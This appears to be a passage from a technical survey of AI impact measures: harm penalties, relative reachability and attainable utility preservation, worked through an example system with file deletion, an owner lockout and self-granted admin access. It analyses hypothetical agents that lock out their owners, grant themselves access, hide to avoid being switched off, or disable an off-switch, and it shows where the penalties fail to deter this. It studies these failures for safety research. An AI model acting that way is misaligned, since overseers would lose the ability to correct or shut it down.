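Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival is the same, but half of the 20 per cent killed by the second treatment would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The first treatment's expected harm is 0. They also applied the measure to a statistical model of doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and found that a dose slightly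 lower than the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

In the eight-setting system, suppose utility is the number of files the owners can open, and the comparison takes place after the restart. The registry edit and the lockout then each do 3 units of harm, because the lockout keeps the owners from opening three files even though the files are intact. The tidy-up does none. This ranking is much better than any produced by counting settings, entirely because of the utility function. But to write that function, the designer had to specify what the owners want, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. The self-granted access right also scores 0, because an unused right doesn't stop the owners from opening any files.

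The default action need not be inaction, which is one way to avoid the problem of the moving car. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained simulated vehicles and measured harm against a default of braking as hard as possible. A vehicle incurred a penalty only if it broke a safety limit, for example by hitting an obstacle, and braking would have prevented or lessened the breach. On a track with uncertain grip, the best version of a small rover caused harm, by this definition, in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for four methods that made no comparison with braking. For a tractor-trailer that had to park, the figures were 11 per cent and 16 to 20 per cent. The researchers designed a default by hand for each vehicle. That is reasonable for a truck, but it's hard to say what the equivalent of braking would be for an agent with access to a company's whole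 network.

Other researchers doubt that a default action is the right reference. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. Its passenger, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob would have been injured far more if the car had done nothing, so by that comparison the car did not harm him. Bob disagrees, and says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. The paper instead compares the outcome with a default level of well-being. People will argue about what that level should be, and Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition makes this argument explicit.

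Another of their cases is a problem for the whole counterfactual view. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just as rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so the final outcome is the same with or without the bombing, yet the drone plainly harmed them. Similarly, an agent could wipe three files that a restart was going to destroy anyway and receive no penalty if the comparison were made after the restart. For cases where their simple formula isn't enough, Richens and colleagues have a more complicated version that takes account of the path to an outcome. They reply that the rival definition sometimes blames harmless actions and is too hard to compute outside small models.

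In *Counterfactual Harm*, the statisticians Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different objection, which is that switching to whichever option harms fewer people can lead to one that harms most of them. They construct an example in which tuberculosis patients can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. The rule leads in a circle because it counts how many people are worse off and ignores by how much. The formula of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because it weighs the size of each loss and, with a fixed default, gives every option a single number.

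Sawant and Stensrud's other complaint, which applies to both versions, is that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect trial can only put limits on how many people a treatment harmed. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, go further and argue that, under the assumptions of their opponents Mueller and Pearl, detecting harm never strictly requires counterfactual reasoning. Software is an easier case than medicine, since a tester can often restore a saved copy of a machine and run it again without the agent's action. Nothing is random in the eight-setting system, and under both approaches the registry edit causes the owners to lose three files.

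Harm penalties can still miss delayed harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) subtracts from each step's outcome a penalty proportional to the *harm rate*, the probability that the chosen action turns out worse than a reference action. In the paper's example with four patients and two rounds of treatment, operating on everyone both times gives a total outcome of 30 and harms patients half the time. Using surgery only in the first round gives 29 and halves the harm rate. But the harm rate compares outcomes only at the same step as the action. When an agent makes the registry edit, all three files are still there, so the harm rate is 0. When the files disappear at the restart, every action available at that step leads to the same loss, so the harm rate is 0 again.

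## The reachability view: impact is the loss of states that can still be reached

After comparing the world with and without an action, a designer still has to decide how much each difference counts. On the reachability view, a difference counts if it puts states of the world out of the agent's reach. A robot that stacks forty chairs in a corridor changes a lot, but it can put every chair back, so its impact is close to zero. If the robot instead shreds the only copy of a will, it changes just one sheet of paper, but it can never again reach a state of the world that contains the will.

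A reachability penalty looks promising for small actions because it does not depend on the size of the change. It is also easier to design than a harm penalty, since nobody has to write down what the owners want. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* suggests that ensuring an agent keeps the ability to pursue the right goal may be easier than ensuring it learns that goal, which may be very hard. If the agent has destroyed nothing irreplaceable, its owners can still correct it.

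### Unreachability and relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. The maximum means the agent takes the best available route. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is *undiscounted*, and $R$ is the probability of ever reaching $y$. It is then 1 if the agent can certainly reach $y$, however slowly, and 0 if it cannot.

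The simplest penalty built on this is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

A penalty based on whether the baseline state can still be reached hits its maximum too soon. Any irreversible action reduces the reachability of the baseline to 0 and brings the full penalty of 1. An agent that has broken one vase can therefore break ninety-nine more without increasing its penalty. Similarly, an agent that has to break an egg to make an omelette could then set fire to the kitchen for the same penalty.

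Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which looks at every state and not just at the baseline:

$$L(x) = \max\big(0,\ R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big), \qquad d_{RR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} L(x)$$

The loss $L(x)$ is how much harder it is to reach state $x$ now than it would have been from the baseline. If $x$ is easier to reach, the loss is 0. The penalty is the average loss over all $N$ states.

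The worked example is a room with two vases, which has four possible states. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 3/4.

Comparing reachability state by state also catches damage that a count of remaining options would miss. Suppose the second vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, but the agent breaks the first one instead. Two states are reachable either way. Relative reachability still gives a penalty of 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken. A penalty on lost empowerment could treat the two situations as equal, which is one reason Krakovna and colleagues preferred their own measure.

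The measure is less sensitive to the amount of damage than this example suggests. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one makes half of all possible states unreachable and brings a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the other ninety-nine as well adds slightly less than 0.5 in total.

### The box in the corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard test for these measures. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck forever. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. A score hidden from the agent takes off 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

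Strictly speaking, neither path is reversible. An agent that pushes the box right and then back ends up on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore the exact starting state. This makes the Box world a good test of whether a penalty can distinguish one irreversible move from a worse one.

Krakovna and colleagues ran it with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating how much reward each action leads to in each state. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried the same eight values of $\beta$ as in their conveyor-belt tests and kept the one with the best hidden score over the last 100 episodes.

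Unreachability scored 0 under all three baselines, on a scale where 0 means the box ends up in the corner and 1 is the best possible behaviour. The agent received the full penalty on either path, so it took the shorter one, as it did with no penalty. Relative reachability scored close to 1 under all three baselines because pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

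The evidence that unreachability fails is convincing, because no value of $\beta$ prevented the failure and the formula explains why. Relative reachability's success is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose $\beta$ using the hidden score, which a designer wouldn't have for a new task. Krakovna said on AXRP that a range of values worked in the Box world, but that it wasn't clear whether this would hold in more complex environments.

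### Scoring the four actions

This example uses undiscounted reachability for the eight-setting system and assumes that the agent can also delete files one at a time, so it can initially reach all 256 configurations. The table shows the share of these configurations that each action makes unreachable, followed by two variants in which a setting can never be changed back.

| Action | Settings changed | Relative reachability penalty |
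|---|---|---|
| **A. Registry edit**, before the restart | 1 | 0 |
| **A. Registry edit**, after the restart | 4 | 0.875 |
| **B. Tidy-up** | 4 | 0 |
| **C. Lockout** | 1 | 0 |
| **D. Self-granted access** | 1 | 0 |
| Variant: startup switch stuck in its bad position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variant: one scratch setting stuck | 1 | 0.5 |

The reachability view works best on the stuck startup switch. Relative reachability assigns the edit a larger impact than the tidy-up, the reverse of the ranking from counting immediate changes. This is because the edit makes the 128 configurations in which the switch is good unreachable, while the agent can undo the tidy-up completely.

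The registry edit differs from the other three test actions because the agent can restore the switch at any time before the restart. Until then the agent has lost nothing, so the penalty is 0. After the restart the three files are gone, and the agent can reach only 32 configurations, which combine the switch's two positions with 16 arrangements of the scratch settings. It has lost the other 224 of the 256 configurations, which gives the penalty of 0.875. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty includes this loss only if the rollouts run past the restart, and even then discounting may shrink it.

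The measure depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Until the files disappear, neither an agent that is about to restore the switch nor one that has forgotten about it has lost any reachable states.

The lockout scores 0 whatever time horizon the comparison uses. The agent has kept the new password and can restore the old one at any time, so it can still reach every configuration. The owners have lost access to all of them, but the formula counts only what the agent can reach. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same point about two later methods based on this one, whose penalties protect the agent's own options.

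An agent that grants itself access scores 0 because it loses nothing by doing so. Even if the access made new states reachable, the formula would ignore the gain. Krakovna and colleagues treat ignoring gains as a separate design choice, and also tested a version that penalizes gains and losses alike. In their view, that version also hinders an agent from making improvements. But with one of the baselines, the loss-only version left an agent free to disable its off switch. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the loss-only form but averages the losses over several estimated value functions instead of over all states. Each value function rates how good a state is for one purpose.

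Discounting seems to offer a way to penalize reversible actions at least slightly. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, a repairable vase still takes time to repair, so the states with a whole vase are further away than if the agent had walked round it. But in the eight-setting system, discounting brings back the mistake of the footprint view. Suppose $\gamma_r$ is 0.99 and the agent needs one step for each setting it changes afterwards. The tidy-up then has an immediate penalty of about 0.007 and the lockout about 0.005, because four harmless changes take longer to undo than one serious one.

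### Deciding which losses matter

The last row of the table is a problem for the reachability view. The penalty for getting a scratch setting stuck is as large as the penalty for losing a file, even though nothing depends on the scratch settings.

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argued that no measure of irreversibility can avoid this kind of mistake without some information about what people value. In his thought experiment, a robot's fastest route leads through a shallow pool, and taking it would kick a bucket of water into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If somebody has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of work. If the water is the last bathwater of someone's late husband,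 nothing can restore it.

Telling the robot always to spare the bucket doesn't help. Nearly every action is irreversible in some way that someone could care about, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing.

Krakovna replied under the post that a designer can put weights on the reachable states. The 2018 paper had already suggested this, with human feedback as one way to learn the weights:

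$$d = \sum_{x} w_x\, L(x)$$

She added that an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as it needs less information about them than a full account of human preferences would. The way people have already arranged their surroundings might provide some of that information. Armstrong agreed. He had never claimed that a low-impact agent needs all of human values, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

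But weights on single states can't solve the problem of the scratch setting. Suppose the weights add up to 1. If the setting gets stuck at "yes", the agent loses every configuration in which it is "no", and the penalty is the total weight of those configurations. If it gets stuck at "no", the penalty is the total weight of the rest. The two penalties add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. No choice of weights can therefore make both penalties small, as they should be when nobody cares about the setting either way.

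A description works if it treats configurations that differ only in their scratch settings as the same state. The eight-setting system then has 16 states. The penalty is 0 for a stuck scratch setting, still 0.5 for a stuck startup switch, and still 0.875 for the loss of all three files. An appendix to the 2018 paper similarly uses a measure of how alike states are, so that an agent gets credit for reaching a state close to the one it has lost.

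On AXRP, Krakovna said that the description of the world should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to people. A household robot might learn suitable features through its ordinary work, such as which objects are vases and what colour they are, and a designer could define the penalty over those features. She hadn't tried this. She also thought that a measure containing no human values probably couldn't be useful. An answer in the online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* makes a similar point. Its writer learned from studying relative reachability how much human judgement the description of the world must already contain before a statistic over states means anything.

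Donald Hobson, commenting on Armstrong's post, tried to do without that judgement. He imagined that the water will later go into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts are slightly wrong. The bucket looks the same whether or not the robot has tampered with it, but the tampering greatly changes what happens later. Hobson suggested that the robot could avoid any action that it can predict will affect a large amount of energy, without asking anybody what they value.

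His reactor is a good example of a high-leverage action, and his rule handles it well. The rule would help much less with software, where deleting a file or replacing a password takes hardly any energy. It also doesn't account for the widow's bathwater, as Armstrong's reply implies.

### Keeping future tasks possible

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argued that side effects matter because people will want to do other things in the same place afterwards. A broken vase matters because somebody may want to put flowers in it, and it wouldn't matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

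One approach rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible. During the current task, the reward depends on how well the agent could do if a new task began from its current state. Each new task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by the number of steps taken. An older idea, rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state, is the special case with only one future task.

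To keep the agent from interfering with other people's actions, they add an imaginary reference agent that starts the same future task from the baseline state. The real agent collects the reward only when both have arrived. If it needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the reward is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. The shortfall from what the reference agent would have earned alone is

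$$\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}) = \max(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n)$$

which is the same term that relative reachability adds up. In a world without randomness, the two methods give the agent the same incentives, so the scores in the table carry over.

The new method's advantage is that likely tasks are easier to think about than weights on states. Suppose the owners' future tasks are to open each of the three files, all equally likely, and each task succeeds in any configuration where the file is readable. The penalty is then 0 for a stuck scratch setting, 1/3 for one lost file and 1 for three lost files, so it now grows with the damage. But the penalty for the lockout is still 0, because the agent carries out the imagined tasks, and the agent knows the password.

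Lindner and colleagues object that someone still has to specify which tasks the agent might face. They are right, but an office manager could probably list next month's tasks much more easily than list everything an agent might break.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a related idea to a simulated robot that receives one task at a time from a known set. In one sequence, the robot has to clear a white block out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts the block on the blue region, then has to move it again because the next task needs that space. A planner that estimates the expected effort of later tasks puts it on the white region instead, which takes a little more effort. A bad placement here only leads to an extra move, so the example supports the principle but doesn't test it on irreversible damage.

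Krakovna and colleagues tested the future task method in the Box world and in puzzles where boxes stand in the way of an agent collecting coins. The coins vanish when the agent picks them up, so the task itself is irreversible. With two boxes and two coins, an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start caused two side effects per episode, the same as an agent with no extra reward. The agent rewarded for being able to complete future tasks caused none in either environment.

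These results are somewhat stronger evidence than those of 2018, because this time the researchers chose the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completed its task. A designer could do the same without knowing the safe behaviour in advance.

### Too many states to count

The exact calculation doesn't scale. The 2018 method stores a reachability value for every pair of states. Eight yes/no settings give 65,536 pairs, and forty give about $10^{24}$. Any real computer has far more than forty settings. In the 2020 tests, the exact version of the future tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

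Krakovna and colleagues replaced the exact calculation there with a small neural network that estimates how easily the agent can reach any given goal. The agent still caused about 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. In the Box world, the agent caused none with the exact version and 0.22 with the approximate one. The network had only 30 units in each hidden layer, so these results are weak evidence of how well a large modern network would do.

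The 2018 paper proposed another shortcut, computing reachability only for a set of representative states. The choice of those states is critical for small actions. If all of them have the startup switch in its good position and none involves the files, the penalty won't include the loss of the files.

Most later work moved to a generalization of the idea, attainable utility preservation, which uses reward functions in place of single states. By 2021, researchers had scaled this method up to SafeLife, a large, changing gridworld that was then the most complex test of any impact measure. In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cited relative reachability as background but built on attainable utility preservation.

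Designers can also have a model learn which actions are reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on language models that use software tools, mentions earlier research in which an agent learns this from the order of its observations. If whole vases often come before broken ones and never after them, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. This method takes much less computation than comparing every pair of states, and a model trained on a server's records would probably learn that deleted files without backups stay deleted. But the same records would show administrators changing startup settings and changing them back, so the registry edit would look safe.

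## The attainable-utility view: impact is a change in what can be achieved

Unless a designer adds weights, relative reachability counts every lost state equally, whether or not anybody would want to reach it. The attainable-utility view instead defines an action's impact as how much it changes an agent's ability to achieve goals. This change can be large even when the action moves only one small object. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards. The owner can't use the card, even though it is undamaged.

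*Attainable utility* is the most reward an agent could collect from a given state under a given reward function. If somebody loses the only key to a house, their attainable utility for getting indoors drops sharply.

### Why an event feels like a big deal

Turner began with people's sense of impact. In the discussion under his essay *Attainable Utility Theory*, he says people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about "how well we can get what we want". In his example, a player in a maze wants only to reach a grey tile. Losing all access to the tile is a huge setback, but the player feels it only after learning enough of the rules to realise what has happened.

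The owners in the eight-setting system could be in the same position after the registry edit. If they don't know what the startup switch does, they won't feel any impact until the files are gone. The penalty must therefore be based on the agent's forecast of what people will be able to do, because their reaction comes too late.

Readers of the essay tried to find exceptions. One gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger names a destination, which changes the driver's plans for the whole trip but leaves the driver no better or worse off. The reader would call that an impact, whereas Turner thinks the driver has only learned something. Another reader imagined a distant planet where joy and suffering cancel out exactly, by one's own moral standards. Destroying it would not change what anyone on Earth could achieve, but it would still feel like a big deal to this reader. Turner replied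 that it didn't feel that way to him.

Turner's answer about the taxi is more useful for an impact penalty, since there's little reason to penalize an agent for changing its route when the result is just as good. The readers may still be right about how people use the word "impact". Turner also conceded that his claim is close to a tautology, but he thought it was worth making because earlier researchers had usually described impact as disruption of the agent's surroundings.

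### From people's goals to random goals

A designer who could write down everything people want wouldn't need an impact penalty. Since designers can't, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct their mistakes. Correcting the function doesn't help much if a factory robot has already wrecked an expensive machine. The agent should therefore stay able to do well under the correct reward function, even though nobody has written it yet.

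They propose *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which aims to keep the agent able to do well under many other reward functions. This works if abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, a factory can use the same machine to make many kinds of product, so damaging the machine hurts many goals at once, probably including the right one.

The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary reward functions* $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does as well as it can under $R_i$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

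$$P(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

and the agent receives

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{P(s,a)}{S(s)}.$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, like $\beta$ in the general formula. The scaling term $S(s)$ is the sum of the attainable utilities $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ when the agent does nothing. The penalty is divided by $S(s)$ because the size of the numbers in a reward function is arbitrary, and doubling them all would otherwise double the penalty without changing what counts as success. Suppose an action lowers one attainable utility from 100 to 90 and raises another from 50 to 55. The penalty before scaling is 15 and the scale is 150, so with $\lambda$ at 0.67 the agent loses $0.67 \times 15/150 \approx 0.067$ points.

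### Why gains count

Because the formula uses absolute values, AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This looks odd at first, since it isn't a problem if an agent gets better at the right task.

Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing gains as well as losses because the designers must be able to correct the agent, which may require switching it off. Suppose a robot predicts that they will switch it off unless it hides in the factory. A robot that is off can't earn reward, so hiding raises its attainable utility under almost every reward function. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding, just as it doesn't discourage self-granted access.

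The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that repairs a broken machine makes many goals easier to achieve, so it can receive as large a penalty as one that breaks a working machine. The designer has to hope that the task reward covers the repairs people want.

### Relative reachability as a special case

Krakovna and colleagues put both measures into one formula, which they call a *value-difference measure*:

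$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Each $x$ is a source of value, $V_x(s)$ is how much of that value the agent can get from state $s$, and $w_x$ is a weight. The function $f$ determines how each difference counts. The two measures fill in the formula like this:

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Source of value $x$ | Each state | Each auxiliary reward function |
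| Value $V_x(s)$ | How easily the agent can reach $x$ from $s$ | The most reward the agent can collect from $s$ |
| Weight $w_x$ | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions |
| Function $f$ | Counts losses only | Counts losses and gains alike |

To derive relative reachability from attainable utility, the designer gives each state its own reward function, which is 1 when the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise. If the agent can collect this reward only once, and the state is $n$ steps away, the attainable utility is $\gamma^n$, which is also the discounted reachability of the state. If the agent could instead stay in the state and collect 1 at every step, the attainable utility would be $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times as large when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The designer must also choose the $f$ that counts only losses.

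Attainable utility allows goals that no single state can express, such as keeping a floor clean for as long as possible. It can also take far less computation. For the eight-setting system, AUP with thirty auxiliary reward functions requires 7,680 values, thirty for each state, while relative reachability requires 65,536.

### Random rewards in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds in 2019. Two are versions of the earlier tests, one with a box (now a crate) and one with a vase on a conveyor belt. In the third, a person paces across the agent's path. In the fourth, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should let it arrive. The fifth has an off-switch.

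The agent earned 1 point for the rescue in the vase world and 1 point for reaching a goal square in the other worlds. A hidden score subtracted 2 points for the side effect, so an agent that finished the task but caused the side effect scored −1. By default, the agent had 30 auxiliary reward functions, a discount factor of 0.996 and $\lambda$ at 0.67. Each auxiliary function assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so none contained information about crates or people. The agent learned to estimate the attainable utilities over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000.

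They also compared AUP with versions that changed one design choice each. Most of these agents had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead. These are the results without the off-switch world:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, learned without a model | pass | pass | pass | pass |
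| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The most surprising result was that five random reward functions were enough for the agent. If abilities under different reward functions were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of functions before one resembled the true goal. The result is good evidence that abilities are correlated in worlds like these, where a crate in a corner rules out a large share of possible states.

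The results provide less evidence about the other differences between AUP and relative reachability. In these four worlds, the version of AUP that counted only losses did as well as the full one, so the only experimental evidence for counting gains comes from the off-switch test. Relative reachability failed in the vase world because of its baseline, and Turner expects it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains.

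The scaling term gives $\lambda$ a natural upper limit here. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn anything under any auxiliary function. The penalty for that step therefore equals the scale, and the agent receives $1 - \lambda$ for finishing. It never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1, and it starts pushing the crate into the corner again if $\lambda$ is too small, so a designer can start near 1 and lower $\lambda$ step by step.

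### A larger world

These worlds had a few dozen states, and each contained a single, immediate side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell in a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and creates or destroys cells. No cell can appear or die in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent may disrupt a moving pattern just by coming near it, and the effects can spread for a long time. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) stated that AUP and similar measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

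*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states, too many to give each one a random reward. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input. The autoencoder reduced each observation to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize this reward. It then trained on the actual task for about 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of AUP had no scaling term.

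The agent's tasks were to build patterns of grey cells or remove red ones, and it earned nothing for sparing the green cells nearby. A hidden score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward for the task |
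|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP clearly reduced side effects, but the size of the reduction varied widely. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the result was weaker than the one in the table. The AUP agent caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent and earned 98 per cent of its reward. The researchers adjusted their settings using only that task, and they tested every agent in the worlds where it had trained.

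They included an agent with a simple footprint penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state. This agent caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random cells, though it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing and wandered about, probably because the penalty also counted changes it hadn't made.

The footprint penalty had an advantage in the static tasks, where counting changed cells comes close to measuring the hidden score. Since the hidden score also depends on how much the green cells change, SafeLife is a poor test of whether AUP penalizes a small but important change more than a big, trivial one. It does test whether an agent can learn to avoid damage that develops over many steps.

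Nobody fully understood why the method worked. In the gridworlds, more auxiliary functions had led to fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one function worked well and four or eight worked poorly. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility under most reward functions, so one function can represent the rest. They also found that the agent became more cautious when the penalty strength $\lambda$ rose to 0.5 instead of 0.1, and that it stopped moving at higher values.

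Researchers still build on the idea. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi uses an extension of AUP as one of five parts of an agent's goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the penalty but replaces attainable utilities with other scores.

### Scoring the registry edit and the access right

In the eight-setting system, suppose one auxiliary reward function pays 1 for every step on which all three files are readable. With a discount factor of 0.99, being able to keep the files forever is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A second function pays 1 for every step on which the agent holds the administrator right. Counting reward from the step after the action, the attainable utilities are:

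| Action | After acting | After waiting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Registry edit**, before the restart | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **A. Registry edit**, after the restart | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **D. Self-granted access** | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The first function gives the tidy-up a gap of 0, and the lockout too, because the agent can still open the files.

The registry edit has the largest possible gap after the restart, as its owners would want. The gap is 0 before the restart because, as under relative reachability, the agent could still restore the switch.

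Without rollouts, an agent that makes the edit and leaves it in place never receives a penalty for the lost files. Until the last step before the restart, it could still save them later whether it acts now or waits, so it receives no penalty for them. On the last step, waiting means losing the files, but it brings no penalty because waiting is the baseline. Restoring the switch on that step would bring a gap of 100, so the agent would receive the maximum penalty for saving the files.

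With an inaction rollout that runs past the restart, the agent receives the penalty of 100 as soon as it makes the edit.

### A ceiling on reversible actions

The low scores have a general cause, which Turner and colleagues proved in an appendix. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can always get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps. Then the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

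$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one in $k$ steps. At worst, it earns no reward on the way, and it can then achieve whatever it could have achieved by starting in the better state.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 1 for a change that the agent can reverse in one step, about 3.9 for four steps and 50 for 69 steps. The low limit for easily reversed changes is useful in SafeLife, where an agent can move crates out of its way and put them back for a small penalty, but it is a serious weakness for high-leverage actions. If the agent can flip a setting back in one step, the immediate gap is at most 1, no matter what the setting controls. The harmless tidy-up could have a larger gap, about 3.9, if the agent has to reset the four scratch settings one at a time and an auxiliary function rewards one particular arrangement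 of them.

### The penalty for "disable"

Self-granted access gets a gap of only 1 because the agent could take the right one step later. Waiting costs it a single step of reward. Turner and colleagues found the same fault in their own method, using an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The auxiliary function pays 1 for every step on which the agent is on. They put the attainable utility at $1/(1-\gamma)$ if the agent disables the switch at once and at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ if it waits, so the penalty is

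$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1.$$

The intended comparison was with an agent that has shut down and can't earn any reward. That would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor used in the experiments. The calculation goes wrong because $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally under $R_i$, which here means disabling the switch on the next step.

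Rollouts fix this. If both simulated agents do nothing until the two steps are over, one is on and the other is off, so the gap is as large as it should be. This works because the chance to disable the switch has passed by then.

The simulated agent without the administrator right can always take it on the next step, however long it has been idle, so the comparison is always 100 against 99. If this is the only auxiliary function and $\lambda$ is 0.67, the scaled penalty is 0.67/99, or about 0.007. The agent will take the right if doing so gains it more task reward than that. A more patient agent receives a smaller penalty, because the scale grows as the discount factor approaches 1 while the gap stays at 1.

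### A different scale

In 2020, Turner accepted that comparing an action with one step of waiting lets an agent prevent a shutdown five minutes away for practically no penalty. He proposed dividing by what the agent loses if it waits, in place of everything it could achieve. He also replaced the auxiliary functions with the agent's own task reward, on the grounds that an agent wants power in order to do better at its task. Finally, he counted only gains. If nothing is random, the penalty becomes

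$$\lambda\, \frac{\max\big(0,\ V(s_a) - V(s_\varnothing)\big)}{V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $V$ is the attainable utility for the task, $s_a$ is the state after acting and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after waiting.

Suppose the agent's task gives a reward of 1 for every step on which it holds the administrator right. The gap is still 1, but the agent loses only 0.99 by waiting, so the penalty is about $1.01\lambda$, compared with about $0.01\lambda$ under the old scale. This hundredfold increase does not require the chance to run out.

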